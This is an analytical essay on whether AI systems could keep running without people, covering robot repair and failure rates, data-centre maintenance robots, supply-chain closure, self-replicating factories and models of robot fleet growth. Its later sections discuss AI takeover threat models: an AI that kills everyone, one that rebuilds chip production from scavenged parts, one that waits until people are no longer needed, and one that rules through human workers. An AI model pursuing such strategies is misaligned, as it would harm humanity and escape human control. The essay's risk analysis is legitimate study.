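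The length of a repair matters as much as the time between failures. The AgiBot robots that practised packing phones went about 35 hours between faults. A fleet of these robots would spend 23% of its labour on repairs if a typical repair took eight hours, but only 1.4% if it took half an hour.

### Failures that no machine can fix

So far the model assumes that robots can fix everything. Let u be the share of failures that are beyond them. A robot then goes through 1/u failures on average, counting the last, so its mean life is

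T / u

With a failure every 168 hours and u at 1%, a robot would last an average of 16,800 hours, or 1.9 years. If nobody made new robots, a fleet of 10,000 would shrink to about 5,900 after one year and 740 after five.

Faults that robots can always repair don't change the mean life. Suppose a loose connector doubles the number of breakdowns, but robots can always push it back in. T halves to 84 hours, u halves to 0.5%, and the mean life is still 1.9 years. Teaching the robots one rare, difficult repair would therefore do more to make the fleet last than preventing many easy faults.

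The supply of parts matters just as much. Suppose another tenth of all failures need a new part. Robots can repair these failures while parts are available, but once the stock runs out, u jumps from 1% to 11% and the mean life drops to about nine weeks. A fleet of 10,000 robots would use 1,000 parts and lose 100 robots a week. Stripping the lost robots could replace the supply only if each yielded ten good parts of the right kinds, which seems optimistic because the parts in greatest demand are the ones that wear out in every robot.

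In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Lee said robots that broke down once a week would be good enough if an AI needed only a thousand of them. But the share of labour spent on repairs, r/T, is the same for a thousand robots as for ten million, so having more robots doesn't by itself make weekly breakdowns unmanageable. Having to travel far to repair them can. If a repairer spends two days travelling to a mine and two days coming back, r rises from eight hours to 104, and repairs take 62% of all labour.

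Two robots stationed at the mine could repair each other without the journey. But with these figures, about every eleven weeks one would fail while the other was already broken, and help would have to come from elsewhere. Lee's stronger point is therefore that the work is so scattered.

### Changing a battery

Some robots can already do the simplest kind of servicing for themselves. In July 2025, the Chinese company UBTECH released a video of its Walker S2 humanoid walking to a charging station and swapping its empty battery for a fresh one, as Ngo (2025) reported in *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries*. UBTECH claims the swap takes less than three minutes. According to heise online's *Working 24/7*, recharging takes up to 90 minutes, and a person previously had to change the battery.

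If a charge lasted two hours, a robot that stopped for 90 minutes to recharge would work 57% of the time, while one that stopped for three minutes to swap batteries would work 98%. The battery-swapping robot also has a second battery that takes over if the main one fails.

UBTECH's engineers made swapping batteries as easy for the robot as they could. The batteries are identical, always in the same place, and never rusted in. People still install the charging rack and replace batteries that no longer hold a charge. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that the chipmaker Texas Instruments has bought Walker S2 robots for its factories, but that UBTECH's partnerships with large technology companies have so far been limited to pilots and proof-of-concept tests.

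### Repairs in data centres

Data centres are a more demanding test, and they matter directly to an AI that has to keep its own computers running. In *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues described robots they had built at Microsoft to repair network links. Many of these links are optical fibres that plug into transceivers, small devices that turn electrical signals into light and back.

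When a link fails, a technician first pulls the transceiver out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in. This often works, because it restarts the device and may improve the electrical contact. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fibre, where a speck of dirt can interrupt the signal. If cleaning doesn't help, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch behind it. A repair usually takes days, although technicians get to urgent ones within hours.

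Microsoft's prototypes can do the first two steps. One robot uses cameras to find the right transceiver, slides a thin gripper between the cables and pulls the transceiver out. Microsoft says thin, flexible cables make it harder for a robot to interpret what it sees and decide what to do next. Another machine separates the fibre from the transceiver, inspects both, cleans them and puts them back together. It can inspect eight fibre ends in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes.

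If the cleaning machine can't confirm that the parts are clean, it calls for a person. People also lay all new cables, which the researchers had not yet tried to automate. Hong and colleagues gave no success rates and thought a fully self-maintaining data centre was many years away. They adapted the scale that engineers use for driverless cars. Their version runs from level 0, where technicians do everything by hand, to level 4, where machines do every repair without supervision. They placed their work between level 2, where a person supervises or steers a robot through particular tasks, and level 3, where the robot completes whole tasks with little supervision.

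Other companies have started trials in working data centres. Data Center Dynamics' *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment* describes video of Google's robots working in one of its facilities. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that a pair of two-armed robots have been practising with network cables at Meta's site in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing one type of robot arm for restarting servers and another for reseating components.

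The Altoona robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners, can't tell a red warning light from a green one because their cameras are greyscale, and sometimes need people to move them between buildings. One worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, said there had been many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

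We can infer little about the model's u from machines taking over 80% of the work. If the remaining 20% included every failure that needed a new cable, a data centre without people would still lose its links one by one. It would lose them more slowly if robots could recover parts from old equipment. RoboticsTomorrow's *Data Centers Are Expanding* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services has processed used hardware with machines, which extended the hardware's useful life by one to two years.

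Robots might also prevent faults. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance can avoid 30 to 40% of the system timeouts that hardware failures cause. Avoiding 35% of failures would lengthen T by about half. But Hong and colleagues explain that data centres do little preventive maintenance because technicians are expensive and can disturb one cable while reaching for another. A gentle robot could do this work when the network was quiet, but it would cause more faults if it were clumsy. Bai (2026) reports in *Meta prova i robot nei data center* that robots in earlier industry trials sometimes crushed servers while attempting simple tasks.

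### Limping, swapping modules and healing

A damaged robot can sometimes keep working without being repaired. In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that formed a model of its own shape by moving its joints and sensing how its body tilted. After the researchers shortened one of its legs, the robot revised the model and used it to find a new way to walk.

Antoine Cully and colleagues made this kind of recovery much faster in 2015. They first had a computer simulate an undamaged six-legged robot and store about 13,000 ways for it to walk. When they broke or removed one of the real robot's legs, it tried a few promising stored gaits and used each result to revise its predictions for similar ones. It usually found a working gait in less than two minutes.

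These robots learned to limp, but people had to fit the new leg. Limping is still of some use to a fleet, because a robot that can get itself to a workshop saves a repairer the journey. Limping also gives the fleet time to find a part.

In *Robot Metabolism* (2024), Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, including Lipson, wanted robots that could also replace the leg. Their definition of robot metabolism requires a robot to grow or repair itself without physical help, except from other robots made of the same parts, and to take in only energy and robot parts.

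Their robots are made of identical bars. Each bar is 28 centimetres long, has motors that extend it to 43, and has a magnet at each end. Six bars can form a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, and a seventh can serve as a walking stick, which makes the robot about two-thirds faster down a slope. In the test closest to a repair, the walking stick was running out of power. The robot attached itself to a spare bar, and the failing one shrank, let go and rolled away. The robot then toppled over twice to get into position, picked up the spare and walked off with it. All of this took about six minutes.

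A person steered the robots by keyboard in every physical test, although some movements followed prewritten sequences. The researchers also built the slope that the robot needed to pick up the spare. In another test, one robot helped loose bars form a new tetrahedron. The researchers spent 61 trials finding an arrangement that made this possible, and after the last change it worked three times in ten. To see how much the operator contributed, they ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars received random commands for 20 minutes, and none produced a tetrahedron.

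Identical modules make repair easier because any working bar can replace any broken one, so a dead robot always contains the right kind of part. But a machine made of general-purpose bars does most jobs badly. Larger structures also come apart more easily, because their weight grows faster than the strength of the magnetic joints. And the robots can't make new parts from raw materials, as an animal grows tissue by eating grass. They need finished bars, complete with motors and batteries, which people build from more than $200 of materials each.

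Some materials can close a crack or cut on their own. In 2001, Scott White and colleagues filled a plastic with tiny capsules of liquid. When a crack broke the capsules, the liquid flowed into the gap and hardened, which restored up to 75% of the plastic's toughness. Each capsule worked only once. In 2017, Seppe Terryn and colleagues made soft grippers and artificial muscles from a rubbery material whose chemical bonds open when it is heated and form again as it cools. Cuts closed after the researchers heated the material to about 80°C, and the same spot could heal repeatedly.

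This answers part of Lee's point about the finger that heals. A robot with such a skin could survive many cuts that would otherwise need a patch. But the skin would not repair a worn gear or a failed circuit board, which are more likely to permanently disable a robot.

### A failed cooling pump

A more ordinary repair involves a pump that circulates cooling water through a data centre. The pump has a worn bearing and has begun to vibrate. The table goes through the job, assuming the data centre has good sensors and a spare pump in its storeroom.

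| Step | What it involves | How far machines already do it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Notice the vibration or falling flow, then find the cause | Mostly. Sensors raise the alarm and software narrows down the cause, but a technician usually confirms it |
| Access | Cut the power, close the valves, drain the pipe, take off the guard | Partly. Software can stop the motor and close motorised valves, while people turn the other valves and remove the guard |
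| Removal | Disconnect the wiring, undo the bolts, lift out the pump | Hardly at all. Technicians do this, with a hoist if the pump is heavy |
| Replacement | Fetch the right pump, fit new seals, line up the shafts, tighten the bolts | Only in factories, where robots fit parts and tighten bolts on new machines |
| Testing | Refill the pipe, let out trapped air, look for leaks, check the vibration | Partly. Sensors measure flow and vibration, while people let out the air and look for drips |

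Machines already do most of the measuring and switching, and people do most of the handling, some of which is very precise. If the pump and its motor have separate shafts, a technician may have to line them up to within a tenth of a millimetre or less, often with a laser instrument. The simulated arm that learned to put a peg into a hole could not have done better than 1.27 millimetres however much data it collected, so a repair robot would probably need the laser too.

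Repairs are also difficult because they can take many steps. If a repair takes 50 separate actions and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will finish the job without a mistake only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per action, it will do so about 95% of the time. Many mistakes are harmless, such as dropping a bolt that the robot can pick up, but snapping the bolt off in its hole creates a new and harder repair.

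On the other hand, the robot may have plenty of time. Data centres usually have a standby pump that starts when the main one stops. If the standby has an MTBF of 50,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a week-long repair is about 0.3%. A robot that took a week to do a technician's afternoon job would be useless to most businesses today, but it might be good enough for an AI with no technicians.

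### The least uniform of physical jobs

Repairs vary far more than the assembly work that factory robots do well. Broken machines differ in age, make and how they failed, and earlier repairers may have altered them. Hong and colleagues point out that many network links fail only intermittently, depending on temperature, humidity or vibration, so technicians often need several attempts to fix them.

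Sharing what each robot learns helps with some of this variety. If 10,000 robots each fail once a week, a fault that accounts for one failure in 10,000 will turn up about once a week somewhere in the fleet, and every robot can learn from it. There is no such supply of examples for a turbine built to order forty years ago. Robots are therefore likely to become good at repairing other robots, and other equipment that exists in large numbers, well before they can repair everything in an old power station.

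People can also make the work more uniform by changing the equipment. Lee suggested giving the world's machines bigger knobs. Hong and colleagues found dozens of transceiver designs in use in data centres. The end that plugs into the switch follows a standard, but the end a person grips varies in shape, material and stiffness. They recommend reducing this variety so robots can handle every transceiver in much the same way.

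Hong and colleagues also doubt that the robots should look like people. Human fingers barely fit between the cables, and some racks are too tall for a person to lift heavy equipment out safely. They prefer a group of small machines that share common parts, which would be cheaper than a humanoid and easier to repair. But a gripper shaped for transceivers can't undo the bolts on a pump, so a site would need many kinds of machine, with spares for each. They recognise a related danger that today's data-centre technicians might end up maintaining the robots instead.

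The most thorough kind of redesign puts the robot inside the equipment. Lightwave's *Robots in the Data Center* describes a switch with a built-in robot that unplugs an optical fibre and reconnects it elsewhere within 20 seconds. Without the robot, operators may wait days or weeks for a technician. The fibres never leave their enclosure, so they don't need cleaning, which is one of the hardest steps in a repair.

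Engineers can adapt a site further to robots if no person will ever work there. Bai quotes Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices as saying that customers want humanoid robots to run their data centres so that they can keep the buildings hotter and dark. In orbit there is little alternative to robots. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) is a design study for computers in space that robots would maintain by swapping standard cartridges. For one megawatt of computing, a cautious version of the plan allows for 323 to 349 swaps a year, or almost one a day. The hardware that makes the station repairable would weigh 3 to 7.5 tonnes, a considerable load to launch by rocket.

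In the station the study describes, dedicated machines would do routine work, along with robots that people supervise or steer remotely. Visiting robots would bring heavy tools, rescue disabled units and replace the local robots when they fail. Nobody has built such a station, and the study lists robots that can recover other robots among the things engineers still have to develop.

On the ground, a pump could similarly slide in and out like a drawer, with guide rails to line it up and connectors that seal themselves. A robot could then change it in the same few steps each time. But companies have already installed a vast number of pumps that don't slide out, and many will stay in use for decades. If people disappeared, redesign would help only with the equipment they had already replaced.

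Replacing whole units also uses far more material than repairing them. A technician might fix the vibrating pump with a new bearing, while the robot would remove the entire pump. Other robots could replace the bearing later in a workshop, where the light is good and every pump arrives on the same stand, but they would still need a new bearing. The orbital study allows for 2.9 to 4 tonnes of replacement hardware per megawatt each year. At that rate, its local stock of 2 to 2.5 tonnes would last roughly six to ten months. A gigawatt of computing would need thousands of tonnes a year, and the study relies on warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff to supply it.

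## Can the industry behind AI run and grow without people?

A robot that replaces a worn pump needs another pump, and people still run the mines and factories needed to make one. Without people, AI's machines would have to supply all their own parts, including the chips that run the AI. To increase in number, they would have to build new machines faster than the old ones wore out.

### From quartz to a working chip

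Globaia's interactive map *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* traces the physical supply chain of an AI chatbot through 13 countries and more than 60 companies. The chain begins with quartz, and chipmakers use the purest kind mainly for crucibles, the pots in which they melt silicon before drawing it into a single large crystal. Two operations at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply more than 80% of the world's commercial high-purity quartz, according to an estimate in Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*.

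Hurricane Helene shut both operations in September 2024. Sibelco, which owns one of them, reported only minor damage, but people had to clean up, make repairs and restore the power. ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* reported in October that production had restarted. Without people to do this work, minor damage might have closed the mine for good.

Manufacturers slice the silicon crystal into wafers and build chips on them layer by layer. They print each layer's pattern with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print them. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML has more than 5,000 suppliers. Two of them, the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf, make parts that nobody else can make, according to *The Machine Behind AI*,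 an unsigned online report.

Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, but the same report found that all three depend on TSMC for packaging and on the Japanese company Ajinomoto for a film, so losing either supplier could stop all three. Chip factories also need helium, and Truthdig's *$9 Trillion Collapse Machine* reports that one supply has stopped and will take years to restore fully after an Iranian drone attack.

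The table shows the main stages and the work that people still do at each.

| Stage | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz mine | Dig, crush and purify | Drive vehicles, plan the digging, repair roads and power lines |
| Wafer plant | Grow, slice and polish crystals | Replace crucibles, service furnaces, investigate defects |
| Lithography | Print the patterns | Build, ship, install and service the machines |
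| Chip factory | Carry wafers and run most routine steps | Maintain the machines and adjust their settings |
| Power | Generate current and make small adjustments | Deliver fuel, repair lines, restart plants after faults |
| Cooling | Circulate water and air | Replace pumps, clear blockages, stop leaks |
| Transport | Carry the cargo | Drive lorries, crew ships, fly aircraft |

Machines already do most of the work at some of these stages, but production would still stop if people left any one stage. However, much of the chain's complexity comes from competition, because firms profit by buying from the single best supplier. Other ways of making a chip may exist, and nobody knows how short the chain could be if an AI accepted slower, much more expensive chips.

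### Machines that build themselves

An old objection to self-copying machines is that they would need a complete description of themselves. Because that description would be part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann found a way around this problem, as Freitas and Gilbreath explain in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

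Von Neumann imagined a machine surrounded by spare parts, with its instructions on a tape. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the right one, puts it back if not, and keeps going until it has assembled a second machine. It then copies the tape without interpreting it and gives the copy to the new machine, so the tape has to describe only the machine and not itself. He later used a mathematical model, a grid of simple cells, to prove that a machine can copy itself without contradiction.

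But his first machine was given its parts, which can make copying trivial. A robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot would also be making a copy of itself. The harder question is what share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how an industrial system can supply for itself. Engineers call this share closure.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group designed a factory for the Moon that would grow from a 100-ton "seed" using lunar soil and sunlight. Mining robots would dig the soil, a chemical plant would extract the useful elements, and other machines would make parts and assemble them. The group assumed that the seed could produce 100 tons of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself.

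If each factory built only its own copies, and the first took a year to set up, there would be 512 factories after ten years. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that if the factories worked together, and every new machine joined in as soon as it was ready, they could produce about a million tons a year by then. After 18 years they could produce more than four billion tons a year, roughly the output of all human industry when the paper was written. Nobody has built the factory, and these calculations don't include wear.

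To copy itself completely, a factory has to make every kind of part it contains, in large enough numbers and fast enough. If it wore out gearboxes twice as fast as it made them, it would eventually run out of them, even though it could make every kind of part.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can also create new gaps, because that machine has parts of its own. Suppose a factory starts with n kinds of part, and each kind requires on average q new kinds in order to make it. If q is below 1, the total is

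n / (1 − q)

With 1,000 kinds at the start, the total is 2,000 if q is 0.5 and 100,000 if q is 0.99. If q is 1 or more, the list never ends. Human industry makes all its own machines from a finite list of parts, so full closure is possible. Freitas and Zachary acknowledged that nobody knew how small a fully closed industry could be.

### Why the last few percent are the hardest

The NASA group measured one part of the problem, the supply of chemical elements. For an element n, it calculated how many kilograms of soil the factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

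Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ × Iₙ)

Here Oₙ is the element's share of the machinery, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction of it that the chemical plant extracts, which the group put at 0.93.

Suppose a machine is half iron and one thousandth copper by weight. Iron makes up 13.2% of the lunar soil in the study, so the factory would need about four kilograms of soil to get enough iron for each kilogram of machine. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so the factory would need about 75 kilograms of soil to get the one gram of copper required.

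In each of the group's three estimates, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery were enough for 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kilograms for a factory built from only 18 elements and 2,984 kilograms for one that used the 84 elements of American industry. Leaving out rare elements would therefore help far more than digging faster. The group concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that making 90 to 95% on the Moon and importing the rest might be more practical in the near term.

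Earth's miners can dig copper from ores hundreds of times richer than lunar soil, so scarcity matters less here than the difficulty of making precise parts. Freitas and Zachary called the imported items "vitamin parts", and their examples were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but difficult to make. A lunar mine could import a few crates of chips a year, but an AI that had to manage without people would have nowhere to import them from. A factory that made everything except chips might achieve 99.9% closure by weight and still lose its AI when the last chip failed.

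Growth quickly uses up a limited stock of a vital part. Suppose 10,000 robots could double their numbers every eight and a half months, but each new robot needed one imported part and only a million were in storage. The stock would run out after a little over four years. Ten million parts would last only about two years longer.

People are often the last input that a factory can't supply for itself. Freitas and Zachary described a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC was about to open, where robots would build other robots "virtually without human intervention". The plant would still have 100 supervisory staff, and the company expected 200 within five years, when output would have quadrupled. That was less than a tenth of the usual number.

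A system might reach full closure gradually instead. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2017) models a lunar industry that begins with machines unable to copy themselves fully. People operate them from a distance, and each generation makes a larger share of the next until the industry can supply itself. In the model, this takes about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of equipment from Earth. The lunar industry relies on imports during those years, and an AI industry could similarly rely on people until it no longer needed them.

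### What would stop first

If people vanished today, the electricity supply would probably fail first. Some power stations would shut down automatically, others would run out of fuel, and faults that people normally fix would spread. In one online debate, a participant expected grids to collapse within days and data centres to have no power after about two weeks. Nobody has tested that estimate, and places with plenty of hydroelectric power might keep their power longer.

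Chip factories would stop when the power failed, and the half-finished wafers in them would probably be ruined. Existing chips would keep working for years after the grid failed if they had another source of power.

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, concluded that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would also destroy itself. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had written that losing to a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. Heninger considered whether the AI could first persuade or enslave the people whose skills it needed, but he thought this would be much harder than winning over a small group, because those people are spread around the world and would all have to cooperate.

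One reader objected that Heninger hadn't tried to solve these problems as an AI would, and had overlooked obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but thought the interesting question was how long. Heninger's argument is convincing about electricity and chips today, but an AI with long-term goals would then have a reason to wait, and the wait gets shorter as firms automate more of the chain.

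### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

The online debate about the grid began with one such partial solution. In it, everyone suddenly dies, leaving one AI as clever as von Neumann on a single chip, with a solar panel and two robots that it operates remotely. Each time the robots find another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots also build more robots from scavenged parts. In time, the AIs learn to make chips. The critic who had predicted the grid's collapse conceded that, with solar power, an AI could rebuild the supply chain "painfully and slowly".

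The plan's first step depends on AI becoming far more efficient, because the most capable systems today need many chips working together.

Power is a smaller problem. A 400-watt household solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, so a chip that draws 700 watts day and night would need about ten panels, plus batteries for the night. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but a capable electrician could rewire them. The AI could also run the chip more slowly or only by day. Panels can last about 30 years, but the batteries would need replacing sooner.

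The robots are the weakest part at the beginning. Like the pair at a remote mine, both might be broken at the same time about once every eleven weeks, but here no help would come from elsewhere, so they would have to build or find a third robot quickly. The debater noted that $20,000 robots can already make coffee and cook a meal under remote control, but taking a motor out of one machine and fitting it to another is harder.

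Scavenging could then keep a small group of AIs going for a long time. The debater claimed there were hundreds of millions of usable chips, and that a chip kept cool and free of dust could last for decades, much longer than Heninger's five to seven years. Nobody has run recent AI chips long enough to settle this. But even if each chip lasted only six years, a thousand AIs running on one chip each would need about 167 replacements a year. The chips in storage would probably decay before the AIs used them up.

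Making new chips is the longest step. The debater suggested drawing the patterns with a beam of electrons, which is much slower than ASML's method but uses far simpler machines. Low output would hardly matter at first. A standard wafer holds about 60 of the largest chips, so the thousand AIs would need only three wafers a year, or six if half the chips were faulty. The AIs would still have to purify silicon, make the chemicals and get hundreds of processing steps right. Scavenging would give them time to learn, but they would not meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency until they could make chips.

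### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks the chip industry's tacit knowledge might take decades to recover. If it did, most existing chips would fail first. With a sixth failing each year, fewer than 4% would still work after 20 years. Large data centres would be gone by then, though a small AI population with chips in storage might remain.

In Cotra and Lee's conversation, Cotra's first answer was that firms would already have trained AI to do the workers' jobs. That may be true of most jobs, but a supply chain needs every essential job done. If there are 200 such jobs, and AI has an independent 99% chance of having learned each one, the chance that it has learned all 200 is only about 13%.

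AI would therefore have to fill the gaps by trial and error, which is her second answer. How long that takes depends on whether it can work on them at the same time. At three months per wafer, a gap that needs five attempts takes 15 months, and ten separate gaps worked on together could also take 15 months. But a fault at step 300 may not show up until the first 299 steps work, and ten gaps that appeared one after another would take more than 12 years.

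Slow learning and limited durability make each other worse here, because the AI has to finish learning before its chips run out. Learning would be easier if it practised while people were still alive and could correct its mistakes. The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* estimates that an AI in control of one country might build the necessary robotic industry in about a year, and calls chip factories the main difficulty. It gives no calculation for this estimate, and a year is only long enough to make four wafers one after another.

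### How fast machines could multiply

Suppose a fleet of N robots does all the work needed to make more robots, from mining to final assembly. Each year of one robot's work produces b new robots, and a share d of the fleet is lost. The fleet then grows according to

dN/dt = (b − d)N

and its doubling time is

ln 2 / (b − d)

If a robot fails once a week and 1% of failures are beyond repair, d is about 0.52. If b is 1.5, the fleet doubles about every eight and a half months. The fleet shrinks if b is below 0.52. The table compares this loss rate with a lower one.

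| New robots per robot-year (b) | Loss rate 0.52 | Loss rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | halves every 5.8 years | doubles every 2.3 years |
| 0.6 | doubles every 8.7 years | doubles every 1.4 years |
| 1.5 | doubles every 8.5 months | doubles every 5.9 months |
| 3.0 | doubles every 3.4 months | doubles every 2.9 months |

Durability determines whether a robot fleet can grow at all if robots take a lot of work to build, but it hardly matters if they are easy to build, just as bacteria do well despite their short lives. Anyone who argues against AI dominance on the grounds that machines wear out therefore also has to show that machines will remain hard to build.

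The formula assumes that work turns into robots immediately. If the delay is L years, perhaps because the fleet has to build factories first, the growth rate g satisfies

g = b × e^(−gL) − d

If b is 1.5 and d is 0.52, a one-year delay raises the doubling time from eight and a half months to about 19.

Counting only the workers in the last stage of production also overestimates b. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers, which is at least 83 robots per worker each year. A fleet could double in three days if b were 83, but those workers only assemble the robots. Many more people make the motors, metals, chips and electricity.

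### How fast firms could build robots

Denain and Rivière found that production of humanoid robots had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, production would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to about 64,000 in 2026. They don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Even so, they expect production to reach about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

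Earlier cases give some idea of how much a sudden surge in demand could speed this up. American production of fighter planes grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War and 2.8 a year during it. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing, even with huge government funding.

Buildings would be a fairly small obstacle. Denain and Rivière think Chinese firms could build a robot factory in six to nine months, while one in the West would usually take at least two years. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large car plant to electric vehicles. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting all the world's car factories. A car plant has about enough floor space to make as many humanoids as cars, so this seems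 possible for assembly.

The parts would take longer. Every major joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. The world's entire current output of the scarcest types would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. By contrast, there would be enough cameras for well over a hundredfold increase in robots. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 if demand surges at the end of 2027. They think more than 15 million would require unusual luck, especially with reducers.

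Robots also need control chips, and AI companies already want more chips than manufacturers can supply. Fortune (2026) reported in May that building another chip factory may take several years and tens of billions of dollars. Manufacturers are cautious about expanding because demand might crash before they recover the cost. New data centres also need power and metal, including an estimated 30,000 tons of copper per gigawatt, according to Truthdig. Even if car factories switched to making robots within a year, they could soon be waiting for gears and chips.

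### The industrial explosion

Denain and Rivière left out robots that build robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, includes them in a three-stage account of industrial growth. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output about tenfold. Then robots replace those workers, and networks of factories build more factories. Finally, extremely small machines copy themselves within weeks or even days.

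The tenfold gain combines three guesses: that better instructions make workers twice as productive, that better management makes firms three times as productive, and that twice as many people do manual work because AI has taken over office jobs. Two of the guesses are based on the gap between average and top performers. But a top firm may owe part of its lead to better machines or customers, which advice alone can't give to every firm.

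Forethought estimated the first doubling time for the second stage in two ways. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital, so at that rate they could replace all their capital in about two years. Forethought expected AI to shorten this to a year or less by running factories better.

The other method treats a robot as a worker. If it works three times as many hours as a person who earns $40,000 a year, and gets twice as much done per hour, it does $240,000 worth of work a year. A robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthened this to one or two years because the robots would need new factories, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers. Elsewhere in the note, Forethought gives the estimate as "a few years".

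These calculations ignore machines wearing out. If the doubling time is one year without losses, b is 0.69. With a loss rate d of 0.52, the doubling time would be four years instead. That loss rate is probably too high for buildings and heavy machinery, but it may be too low for today's humanoid robots.

Forethought also expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to build. Based on experience in other industries, it estimates that the growth rate will double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. It estimates that Earth could support at most about 100 trillion robots, if they used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Reaching that number from the fewer than 100,000 humanoids built by 2025 would take about 30 doublings.

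If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, all 30 doublings take about six years. If robots never become easier to build, the 30 doublings take 30 years. If the first doubling takes four years, the two totals become 24 and 120 years. The forecast depends mostly on how long the first doubling takes and how quickly growth speeds up, and nobody has measured either for an industry run by robots. Forethought acknowledges that one type of factory or machine that improves slowly could hold back the rest, as Amdahl's law would predict.

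A useful robot may not multiply this quickly. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose lunch-delivery robots worked well on campus but spread slowly. Forethought gives examples of faster growth. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in number about every two years, though they had far more buyers than a campus lunch service.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra predicts that once AI can learn physical skills quickly, automating its own production will mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. Lee thinks this is the slow part. Starship's example supports his view as long as people own the robots and buy them only when they are profitable. It is weaker evidence about robots whose main job is to build more robots, because their numbers would depend on b and d rather than on demand for deliveries.

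## Does an AI-dominated world need machines that can do without people?

Both physical doubts assume that AI must replace human bodies before it can dominate the world. But human rulers have always relied on other people for physical work. A dictator needs millions of people for jobs such as running power stations and driving tanks. An AI that made the decisions could rely on people in the same way, for skilled manual work and repairs.

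### Working to instructions

The society that Cotra and Lee discussed, in which people with cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions, would avoid much of the difficulty of robot repair. Suppose a cooling pump has worn out in a data centre. Someone who had never seen a pump could do much of the work of removing it if the AI told them which valve to close and which bolts to undo. The AI would need to know about pumps, which it could learn from manuals, but it wouldn't need to learn how to move a hand. If the person cut a finger, it would heal, and if they fell ill, somebody else could take over.

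Some skills can't be taught by spoken instruction alone. An AI can tell a beginner where to weld and how hot the metal should be, but the beginner's first few welds will still be poor. The AI also can't feel how tight a bolt is. It would therefore need skilled tradespeople, or would have to wait while beginners practised. Either would be much easier than training robots from nothing, because millions of people already know how to weld.

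Lee thought such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do. If those robots arrived in fifty years, his median estimate for self-sufficient AI, the society could be possible within forty. He was assuming that people would be willing, though he hoped they wouldn't be.

A crude version of the arrangement already exists. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. One advert offered $100 for holding up a sign in a crowded place. The Decoder thought the site was probably just a gimmick. Soon after opening in early 2026, the site claimed more than 81,000 registered workers and about 80 active agents, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. It has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but Qazinform's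 *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* reports that some jobs drew several applicants without anyone completing them, and that people still seemed to be setting up many of the tasks.

The site therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can manage workers. It does suggest that many people would take orders from software for advertised rates of about $25 to $70 an hour, which counts slightly against Lee's doubt. However, these people can turn down any job they dislike, and people governed by an AI might not have that choice.

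### How many people, and how skilled

Cotra and Lee also discussed milestones short of full self-sufficiency. Cotra defines these by how many people a given population of AI systems needs and how much those people have to know. Her example was an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions, without any specialists from chip factories.

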